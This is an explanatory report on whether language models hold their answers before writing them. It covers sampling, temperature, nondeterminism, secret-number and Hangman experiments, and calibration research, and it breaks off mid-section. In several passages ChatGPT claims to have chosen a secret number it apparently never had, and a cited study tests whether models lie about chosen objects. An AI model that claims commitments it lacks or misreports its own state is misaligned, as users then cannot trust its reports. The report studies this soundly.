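# Do language models know their own answers before they give them?

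## How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants run on such models. They write a response in small steps, usually with a random draw at each one. Because even the first word is usually drawn at random, many people conclude that a model can't have an answer before it starts. If a model does carry some trace of its coming answer, or of whether that answer will be correct, developers might be able to read the trace and warn the user, and the model's statements about its own confidence might deserve some trust.

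Judging whether a language model knows its answer in advance requires a fairly exact understanding of how it produces one. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" is enough to illustrate the process. The right answer is Canberra, and a common wrong answer is Sydney. Large current models almost always get this right, so the example here is a small, weak model that sometimes gets it wrong.

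### From the question to the first token

Before the network runs, a program splits the question into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare name may take several, but this report treats "Canberra" and "Sydney" as one token each. Each token then becomes a long list of numbers. In Meta's Llama 3, the list has 4,096 numbers, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026).

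These lists pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and 126 in the largest version of Llama 3.1. Each layer does two things at each token's position. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result at that position alone. Neither step overwrites what was there. Both add to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

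$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running list of numbers after layer $\ell$. These numbers, also known as activations, are the model's internal state at that layer and position. Attention only looks backwards, so the state at a given token depends on that token and the ones before it. The state at the last token of the prompt can therefore draw on the whole question, and it exists before the model has written anything. That makes it the natural place to look for signs of an answer in advance.

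From the final layer's state at that last position, the network computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The whole list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution.

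Krishnamurthy works through a toy case with just three tokens, scored 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Give those scores to "Canberra", to "The" (as in "The capital of Australia is ...") and to "Sydney", ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and the formula yields:

| Temperature | "Canberra" | "The" | "Sydney" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

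(Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46 for the top token at temperatures 0.5 and 2, which look like slips of arithmetic.)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower values make the most probable token more likely and higher values make it less likely, but the ranking of tokens never changes. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so at temperature 1 the weak model opens with "Sydney" in about one run out of ten. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is also called temperature zero, although the formula is undefined at zero. The distribution approaches the greedy choice as $T$ shrinks, and software treats a setting of zero as a request for greedy decoding.

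According to Barolo, greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive text, while plain sampling picks too many odd tokens, because unlikely tokens are so numerous that together they come up fairly often. Services therefore often exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Users can no longer set the temperature for some models, including GPT-5.

### From the first token to the answer

The drawn token goes at the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the possible continuations as a tree that branches at every token, with a single run as one path through it.

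The draw that picks each token is the only random step. The network calculates the scores from the text so far, and once a token is picked, it calculates the next internal state in the same deterministic way. A single draw can still matter a great deal because every later step takes its result as given. If the draw picks "Sydney", for example, the network then continues a text that already contains the wrong answer.

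The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls this the continuation probability. Usually, though, the exact wording doesn't matter. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". All the wordings that give the same answer form an answer class, and the probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings.

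For the Australian question, suppose four in five of the runs that open with "The" go on to name Canberra. At temperature 1, the Canberra class has a probability of 0.66 + 0.24 × 0.8, or about 0.85, and the Sydney class has the remaining 0.15. The most likely answer is therefore much more probable than the most likely first token. A real vocabulary allows far too many wordings to add up this way, so researchers put the question to the model many times, sort the responses into answer classes, and count them. The share of responses in the most frequent class is the model's semantic confidence on that question.

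### Base models, post-trained models and written reasoning

This process works the same way in every current chat model, but the probabilities it produces depend on training. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. As Barolo explains, it treats an instruction as text to complete. It may answer the question about Australia, or it may just as well follow it with a question about the capital of New Zealand, as in a quiz. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of responses that people or automatic checks score highly. This changes the next-token probabilities, so a finding about base models may not hold for post-trained ones.

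A chat service also wraps the question in markers that show whose turn it is. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model produces the first token of the response right after it.

That first token may come long before the answer. Many models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that precedes the final answer, often in a passage that the interface hides or displays separately. Krishnamurthy gives the example of 17 + 25, which a model can work out by writing 30 + 12 before giving 42. The model draws its answer from a distribution that depends on the written steps.

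"Before the first token" and "before the answer" are nearly the same moment when a model answers at once, but hundreds of tokens can separate them when it reasons first. Each of those tokens requires another pass through all the layers. Barolo points out that this helps because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers at once has to do all its computation in one or two passes. Reasoning first also means that the answer could form, or change, at any point before the model gives it. If the weak model starts its reasoning with "The", that token doesn't indicate whether it will answer Canberra or Sydney.

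### How researchers measure what a model knows

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy. If a model is 70% confident in each of a set of answers, it should be right on 70% of them. Calibration is a property of the set, not of any single answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 48 right, or 80%. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 24 right, or 60%. The model is calibrated at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.9. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Here it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of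 equal width.

A model's confidence can mean the probability of a single token (for a multiple-choice question), the semantic confidence over repeated runs, or a percentage the model writes when asked for one. A model could be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal states. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell later used the technique to classify statements given to a language model as true or false. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a standard kind of probe, which multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function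 $1/(1+e^{-x})$. If a state had only two numbers, (2, −1), and the weights were (1.5, 0.5), the total would be 2.5 and the probe's output would be 0.92.

The training labels determine what a probe is meant to detect. Researchers might record the model's state at the end of each of a thousand questions. Labeling each state with the answer the model went on to give produces a probe for the coming answer, while labeling it by whether that answer was correct produces a probe for correctness. Either probe may instead detect something that is only correlated with the label. If a model is good at geography and bad at chemistry, a probe that detects chemistry questions will seem to detect errors.

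AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common score for probes and other detectors. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a correctness probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would not change it, but would ruin the calibration of a detector whose scores had matched its accuracy.

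A good probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal state and checking whether its behaviour changes. The vector is often the difference between two average states. Say the average state is (3, 1) over prompts whose answer is Canberra and (1, 2) over prompts with other answers. The difference is (2, −1). Adding half of it to a state of (1, 1) gives (2, 0.5), which the later layers then process. If "Canberra" becomes more likely, those layers respond to that direction.

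*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) builds its vectors this way from short prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". *Therefore I am. I Think* studies whether a model will call an outside tool, and adds or subtracts the vector at strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

### Four questions about one answer

We can use these tools to divide the question "Does the model know its answer before it gives it?" into four questions, and the weak model illustrates how they differ.

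- Is the first token fixed? At temperature 1 it isn't, because "Canberra" has a probability of 0.66 and two other tokens share the rest. Under greedy decoding it is.
- Is the answer fixed? This asks whether practically every run ends in the same answer class, however it begins. The weak model names Canberra in about 85 runs out of 100, so its answer is likely but not fixed. A stronger model might waver between "Canberra" and "The" as an opening and still name Canberra every time.
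- Does the model carry information about which answer it will give? If it does, a probe on the state at the end of the prompt should be able to tell questions that the model is about to answer one way from those it is about to answer another way.
- Does the model carry information about that answer being right? Here the thing to predict is whether the answer will match the facts, whatever it turns out to be.

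People who say that a model "knows its answer" may mean that the answer is already fixed, that the model carries information about which answer it will give, or that it carries information about whether that answer is right. Any of these can be true without the others. People who use the phrase are rarely talking about the first token.

If a model answers "Sydney" in every run when asked for the capital of Australia, its semantic confidence is 1, but it is always wrong. Wang and colleagues likewise describe semantic confidence as a measure of agreement, not correctness.

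An answer can also be determined before anything in the model indicates what it is. Under greedy decoding, the model and prompt determine the answer to a long multiplication in advance, but no internal state has to contain that answer until the model has written out the working.

The weak model could be the reverse case. Its state at the end of the prompt might encode an 85% probability of answering Canberra, which is information about the answer even before the answer is sampled. Nakkiran and colleagues mean this kind of knowledge when they ask whether a model can predict its own distribution over answer classes, and they note that it doesn't require knowing which class is correct.

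A model might wrongly write "Sydney" from an internal state that a probe can distinguish from the states that lead to correct answers. The network would then contain information about the error, even though that information didn't prevent it.

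## What is fixed before the first token

The claim that a model has no answer until it starts writing appears in classrooms, online arguments and technical papers. In *What Could the Model Have Said?*, a class exercise from the University of Southern California, students type the start of a sentence into a small model and look at its ten most likely next words. Several reasonable words share the probability after "The most important thing about education is", while one word dominates after "The capital of France is". The handout teaches that in both cases the model "hasn't decided what comes next" and has a spread of possibilities instead. People who argue this online often add that the random draw of the next word isn't part of the model, which only supplies the probabilities.

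Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, turn the claim into a formal argument. A user asks a chatbot to pick rock, paper or scissors without naming it. The chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user asks which one. For Jahrens and Martinetz, the chatbot has really chosen only if something hidden inside the model now favours one option, and only if that something isn't simply a function of the conversation. They argue that no current model can meet this condition, because the network computes its internal state from the text:

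$$\text{State}_t = f(X_1, \ldots, X_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(\text{State}_t; Y_t \mid X_1, \ldots, X_t) = 0$$

Here the $X$s are the tokens so far and $Y_t$ is the model's next output. The conditional mutual information $I$ is zero, which means that the state adds nothing to a prediction of the next output for someone who already has the text and the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produces).

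The equation is correct, but it shows less than it seems to. It also holds for a model that answers "Paris" in every run. The text and weights fully determine that model's answer, so the state adds no information beyond them, even though it may well contain the answer. Someone who had the text but couldn't run the network could learn a great deal from reading the state.

"The model has no answer yet" can therefore mean that the first token isn't fixed, that the answer isn't fixed, or that the network contains no information about the coming answer. The random draw isn't evidence that the network lacks that information.

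### The draw happens outside the network

People usually picture sampling as the roll of a weighted die. An equivalent procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, makes it easier to see which part of the work belongs to the model. The sampler takes each token's score, adds a random number to it, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

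Each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the formula on the right gives the resulting noise $g_i$ a particular shape, the Gumbel distribution. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, restate the theorem that makes this useful: the procedure picks every token with exactly its softmax probability. (For a temperature other than 1, the sampler divides the scores by the temperature first.)

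Take three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their logarithms can serve as scores. Two runs with different noise might go like this:

| Token | Probability | Score | Noise, run 1 | Total, run 1 | Noise, run 2 | Total, run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.37 | −0.14 | 0.09 | **−0.42** |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.50 | **0.30** | 0.67 | −0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.19 | −2.49 | 1.03 | −1.27 |

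Run 1 starts with B and run 2 with A, although the network performed exactly the same computation in both. A computer generates such noise from a starting number called a seed, and it can do so before the network starts processing the question. The prompt, weights and seed together then determine the first token in advance, and the rest of the response too, since, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, the text is deterministic once the noise is given.

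So in a sense the seed fixes the first token before the model runs. But the noise enters after the last layer, so the network's state at the end of the prompt is the same for every seed. No probe on the network could therefore predict that run 1 would start with B, though someone who knew the seed could.

Researchers already use this separation. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the noise from one run and replays it after changing the model's input, producing versions of a piece of student writing that differ from the original only because of the change. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the noise as the random state of the sampler, a hidden state that determines the token but is not part of the model.

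The seed is also hard to call a choice. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the probabilities don't dictate how the software samples a token, so a different sampling routine could produce a different token from the same seed. Jahrens and Martinetz similarly point out that even with the same seed, changing the last question from "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" may change the answer from rock to paper. If the chatbot had picked rock earlier in the conversation, the rewording shouldn't change its answer.

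The separation limits how well a model could predict its own first token, because any prediction has to come from the network's state, which is independent of the noise. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policy is to always predict A, the most likely token, which would be right in 60% of runs. Predicting with a second random draw from the same distribution would be right in only 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

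Temperature changes the limit. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises A from 60% to 0.36/0.46, or about 78%. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 47%. The temperature is set outside the network, which has no information about it unless the prompt mentions it. A model that put the chance of starting with A at 60% would be calibrated at temperature 1 and underconfident at 0.5, even though its internal states would be the same.

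### Temperature zero on real servers

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but the same prompt often still produces different responses. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines wants large language models to give consistent answers every time* shows DeepSeek 3.1 giving different answers to one question at temperature zero.

The AI lab Thinking Machines published an explanation in September 2025. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

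Rounding makes two runs differ only if the order of operations changes. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. According to the Thinking Machines post, as quoted by Willison (2025), the unpredictable load on the server is the main reason nearly all such services are nondeterministic, whichever kind of chip they use. The lab also released routines that work the same way for every batch size, and showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, running deterministically with them. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs without the fix.

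*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often rounding changes which token ranks first. Ansari asked open models for random numbers, running the same models on two machines with different chips, software and number formats. Under greedy decoding, the two machines produced the same number in 117 of 125 conditions and different numbers in the other eight. Ansari traces such failures to near-ties, where a tiny difference is enough to swap the top two candidates. An answer with a clear lead should stay the same, although a long response contains many tokens and so many chances for a near-tie.

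Rounding leaves a small gap in the formal argument. On an ordinary server, rounding inside the network can differ between runs, so two runs with identical text can have very slightly different internal states. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can determine which one is chosen. But it affects only the last digits, and nothing suggests that it records a choice the model could use later.

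### The first token and the answer can come apart

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. Its answer begins with "Paris" in 50% of runs, "The" in 30% and "It's" in 20%, but it names Paris every time. Someone who didn't know the random noise used in sampling could always predict the answer, but could predict the first token no more than half the time.

The first token can also be fixed while the answer is still open. A model asked to recommend one French city might begin every response with "The" but go on to pick Lyon in 40% of runs, Nice in 35% and Paris in 25%. Reasoning models routinely come close to this extreme. Ansari found that when Qwen3-0.6B is asked for a random number in its default mode, its first token is the marker that opens its reasoning, with a probability of 0.99965, and this marker gives no hint of the number.

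The limit on self-prediction also applies to answers, where it equals the probability of the most likely answer class instead of the most likely token. This limit is 100% in the Paris example and 40% in the recommended-city example. For the weak model that sometimes mistakes Sydney for the capital of Australia, the limit is 66% for the first token and 85% for the answer.

The sentence about education and the sentence about France both lead to a probability distribution, as the USC handout explains. But the handout's lesson goes wrong with the sentence about France, because practically all the probability is on one answer, and calling that answer undecided tells us very little about it.

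### Asking a model to keep a secret

Questions with no favoured answer are a harder test. A person who secretly thinks of a number has a particular number in mind, and might have chosen a different one on another occasion. The equivalent for a language model would be a run-specific choice, which exists inside one run and could differ in another run with identical text so far. Several groups have tested whether models can make such a choice.

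The best-known version is a thought experiment about twenty questions. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a user who asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. The user then regenerates that response, and sometimes the chatbot names a different object that also fits. That couldn't happen if it had settled on one object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot keeps a set of possible objects and narrows it with each answer. They report no counts, and a different answer alone doesn't show how wide the set is, because a model that would name a piano nine times out of ten would also sometimes name something else.

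Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, built an experiment on the same idea. A model hosts Hangman, the game in which one player picks a secret word and the other guesses its letters. A program plays the guesser. After four turns the experimenters copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they ask whether the secret is some particular word, using the revealed word and four alternatives that fit the letters so far. The model passes if it confirms the revealed word and rejects the rest. Each model played 50 games in each of several setups, at a temperature of 0.3, and passed this often:

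| Model | Visible conversation only | Private reasoning kept | Private notes kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

In the first setup, the experimenters deleted the model's reasoning after every turn, as many chat services do. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness. Pass rates were 2% to 26% without private text and 16% to 82% with the reasoning kept.

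A failure here doesn't always mean that the word was undecided. GPT-OSS 20B usually failed by rejecting every candidate, including the one it revealed in the other branch, and GPT-OSS 120B often failed at Hangman by confirming several. Either habit would make a model fail even if it revealed the same word in every run. The revealed words also varied little. GPT-OSS 120B strongly preferred "planet" and the 20B version "python", while the two Qwen models leaned towards "elephant" and "apple".

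Baldelli and colleagues also tested the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude available in November 2025. All three started a game and answered whether the word contained an A. Gemini's game is the most informative because it displayed a summary of its reasoning. The summary showed that Gemini chose GALAXY in the first turn but used JUNGLE in the second, when it answered that there was no A.

A year later the problem remained in at least one major product. For *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode on 26 November 2026. The host picks a five-digit number without repeated digits, and after each guess announces how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a computer to work out which ones are still possible after each answer.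 The computer chose each guess at random from those.

In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have a number and then contradicted itself, at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. In the fourth game, its first six answers left only one possibility, 73685. The computer guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were right. At the end of four games, it named a number that conflicted with most of its earlier answers (in the first game, with all eight). In the remaining game, it replied that it had forgotten the number.

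Contradictions like these show that a host isn't keeping track, but they don't prove it never had a number, because it could have had one and scored the guesses wrongly. The numbers named at the end are stronger evidence that there was none, since a few scoring errors wouldn't make a real secret number conflict with eight answers out of eight. The study is small, with one account, one language and one day of play.

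Even consistent answers wouldn't prove that the model had picked a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a host that has no secret number but picks each answer at random, with probability proportional to how many of the remaining numbers fit it. This host never contradicts itself, and its games have exactly the same statistical pattern as those of an honest host who picked a number at random, so a guesser can't tell the two apart from the play. In their simulations, both kinds of game took 5.92 guesses on average. They therefore suggest that a program outside the model should pick the number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the first guess, so that the user can check it afterwards.

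In the simplest and cleanest of these experiments, Shkolnikov (2026, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*) showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen and read the probabilities of the ten possible answers directly from the models' scores, without sampling.

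The experimental program wrote "DONE" into the conversation itself, so every run reached that point with the same text and the same internal state. The design alone therefore rules out a run-specific choice. The measurements show that the prompt and weights didn't decisively favour one option either, since the answers were spread over all ten. They also show that these models can keep to a secret choice when they have one. When the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models put about 99.9% of their probability on 8. When asked instead for the number listed at that position, they got it right in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also let the sampler pick an option and added the result to the conversation, and the models then kept to it about 99% of the time.

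These results cast doubt on a common assumption about such games, that the model has actually chosen something. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), one model secretly selects one of ten numbers, another tries to guess it, and the experimenters interrupt at different turns to ask for the number. The number changes over time, which the paper interprets as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found the same drift when there was no secret and almost none when the secret was in the text. New questions and answers change the input and therefore the probabilities, so the reported number can change even if the model never had a belief. *Lying to Win* (2026), which copies games of twenty questions into parallel branches to see whether models deny their chosen object, has the same problem, because a denial is a lie only if the model had chosen an object.

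### What the Hangman theorem rules out

Baldelli and colleagues argue that the failures at Hangman are unavoidable, and they offer a proof. It concerns a host whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. In symbols, the reply $y_t$ comes from a distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far and $x_t$ is the new guess. The rules of the game dictate the correct reply $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$ for any secret $s$. According to the theorem, no such host can guarantee both of these:

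- Its replies are always correct for some fixed secret.
- Until the game is decided, at least one other secret also fits the conversation.

Suppose the board shows three blanks followed by N, E, T, so both "planet" and "magnet" fit. The player guesses L. The host must say yes if the secret is "planet" and no if it is "magnet". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the host has the same distribution over replies, which can't make yes certain in one case and no certain in the other. Answering at random would still make the host wrong some of the time.

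A host that plays "planet" in every game appears to do what the theorem rules out. Its replies depend only on the conversation and the latest guess, and they are always correct for one fixed secret. The second condition also seems to hold, because a player looking at the board can't tell "planet" from "magnet" until L is guessed.

The proof doesn't cover this case because it compares two games with different secrets and the same conversation, and the "planet" host never plays the second game. The last step shows only that the host must fail for some secret. The proof establishes that a host without private text can't have a secret that varies between runs with identical transcripts, but this already follows from the fact that the network computes its state from the text.

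A stricter reading of the second condition would save the theorem but make it close to a tautology. Baldelli and colleagues also phrase the condition as a requirement that the conversation doesn't determine the secret. For someone who knows the weights, the word "planet" was determined before the game began, so the "planet" host would break the rule. The condition then requires that the text and the weights together don't determine the secret, and if they don't, nothing computed from them can.

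A host could even vary its word without private text, as long as its visible text varied too. It might open with "Great!" when the word is "planet" and "Sure!" when it is "magnet". The host could then infer the word from its own greeting without the player noticing. Shanahan and colleagues mention the possibility of recording the object in the visible dialogue in coded form.

The prompt and weights can fix a model's choice before it writes anything, at least for numbers. Ansari asked models for a random integer between 1 and 30 and calculated the exact probability of each integer by adding up the probabilities of its usual spellings, each followed by a stop. With the start of the reply supplied, the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 4B gave 17 with a probability of 0.9996. Qwen3-1.7B gave 15 with a probability of 0.993. The base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 with a probability slightly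 below one in thirty, which is what an even spread would give. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models that Ansari could compare, the post-trained model was further from an even spread.

That also matters for Jahrens and Martinetz's argument. They expect a model's choice to remain spread over rock, paper and scissors because the model learned from the text of many people who would choose differently. This expectation fits base models much better than post-trained ones. Jahrens and Martinetz treat a heavily biased model as an undesirable exception, but for the request in Ansari's study, heavy bias was fairly common after post-training.

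A model can favour a number without keeping it in mind as a secret. Ansari didn't go on to play a guessing game with Gemma, so we don't know whether its answer to "Is it above 20?" would be consistent with 17. A model might reliably produce 17 when asked for the number but not use it when answering questions about the number. In the Hangman experiment, the preferences for "planet" and "python", together with the low pass rates, suggest that something like this does happen.

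### Why kept reasoning makes a difference

The models in the Hangman experiment did far better when they could keep their reasoning, because the reasoning contained the secret word. In one run that word is "planet" and in another it is "puzzle", so the network processes different text even if the visible conversations are identical. Its internal states can therefore differ between the runs, and so can its replies to the same guess. The sampler still chose the word when the model wrote it down, and from then on the word was part of the input, like option 8 in Shkolnikov's experiment.

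Whether this happens in a real product depends on how the developer has built it. Kocakir and Ugurdag examined where an assistant could store a number between turns. The weights are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The server keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens to save time, but it computed them from the text, so they contain nothing that the text doesn't. Long-term memory features store facts about the user, which the user can inspect. The remaining place is the model's reasoning. OpenAI's guidance describes conversations in which the reasoning is discarded after each turn, though developers can now choose to keep it, and newer Claude models keep it by default. Even when the reasoning is kept, it contains the number only if the model wrote it there. Keeping all of it also takes more space. In Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, the full reasoning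 took up about ten times as much space as short private notes. The notes worked as well or better at Hangman for three of the four models, apart from a two-point difference for one of them.

Jahrens and Martinetz suggest another solution, which they haven't tested. A developer could put a random number into the model's input at the start of every conversation and train the model to base its unspoken choices on that number. The model could then make different choices from the first turn in two conversations with the same visible text.

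Hidden reasoning may contain the whole answer before the user sees the first word, whether or not that reasoning is kept. A choice specific to that run can therefore exist before the visible answer starts, because it is already in the text generated so far. The claim that a model has no answer before it begins could be true only if "begins" refers to the first hidden token.

### Why factual questions are different

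All these games ask for an arbitrary choice. The prompt gives no reason to prefer one option, and the question is whether the model has picked one anyway. A factual question usually does favour an answer. If a model answers "Paris" in every run, it doesn't need to make a separate choice in each run. The text and the weights determine both the answer and the internal state at the end of the question. That state could therefore already contain "Paris", and the arguments about secret numbers don't rule this out. They also don't rule out a plan to use a particular word later in a sentence, since that plan could be the same in every run.

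If Shkolnikov's ten options were exactly equally likely, no probe, self-report or outside observer without access to the noise could predict the model's pick more than 10% of the time. For a strong model and an easy factual question, the limit on prediction is close to 100%. These are only upper limits. Researchers still have to test whether a network's state contains the likely answer in a form that anyone can read.

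Many factual questions fall somewhere in between. A model asked for the birthplace of a minor poet might name one town in 40% of runs, another in 35% and a third in 25%. Sampling then determines the answer, and a different seed could produce a different town. Before sampling, the network could contain at most the odds of each town.

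## Whether answer frequencies match accuracy

When a model gives different answers in different runs, how often it gives each one may still be informative. In the example of the minor poet's birthplace, the shares of 40%, 35% and 25% could be good estimates of the chance that each town is right. The frequencies would then reflect a sensible level of confidence, even though the model had no settled answer.

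Suppose that on each of many questions, a model divides its responses 70%, 20% and 10% among three answer classes. Suppose also that it is fully calibrated, so its most frequent answer is right on 70% of the questions, its second on 20% and its third on 10%. Someone who always takes the most frequent answer will be right 70% of the time. Someone who takes a single sampled response will be right only 54% of the time:

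$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.54$$

The model's distribution is the same in both cases. Sampling just passes over the best answer in three runs out of ten.

A lower temperature recovers some of the lost accuracy but worsens the calibration. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 changes the shares to about 91%, 7% and 2%. A sampled response is then right 65% of the time. But the top answer is still right on only 70% of the questions, so its 91% share is far too high.

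Greedy decoding doesn't always produce a model's most frequent answer. Suppose a model opens with "Lyon" in 40% of runs, "The" in 30% and "It's" in 30%, and always names Paris after "The" or "It's". Greedy decoding gives Lyon, although 60% of sampled responses name Paris.

### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

The best-known early evidence that models can be calibrated comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters. They showed each model questions with lettered options and read the probability of each letter as the next token. Each answer was one token long, so differences in wording couldn't split its probability. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with example questions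 in the prompt.

When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This format requires a model to judge each option on its own, whereas ordinary multiple choice only requires it to compare the options with each other.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues tried two other measures. One, P(True), is the probability that a model answers "true" when a new prompt gives it a question and an answer it sampled earlier, and asks whether that answer is true or false. P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but became reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. Adding five of the model's own sampled answers to the prompt helped further on short questions, but less on programming and mathematics.

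P(IK), the probability that "I know", is predicted from the question alone, whereas P(True) also requires a proposed answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia set and marked them right or wrong. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added a small output unit to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label from the last token of the question.

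On new trivia questions P(IK) was well calibrated. On other kinds of task it transferred only in part, as these AUROC scores for the largest model show:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

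Calibration transferred to new tasks less well than ranking did. The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes was 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the version trained on all four tasks. The trivia-trained version's probabilities were mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks.

P(IK) shows that a model can learn to predict its own success from the question alone, but because the training changed the whole network, it doesn't show that the prediction was there beforehand. P(IK) may also partly measure how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. They also describe a problem case, which they credit to Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a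 composite number up to 100 and picks at random, it will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75, whatever it knows about composite numbers.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Reading an answer from the probabilities of option letters makes sense if the response begins with a letter, but post-trained models often begin with something else. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six chat models under greedy decoding and compared the most probable letter with the option each model chose in its written response.

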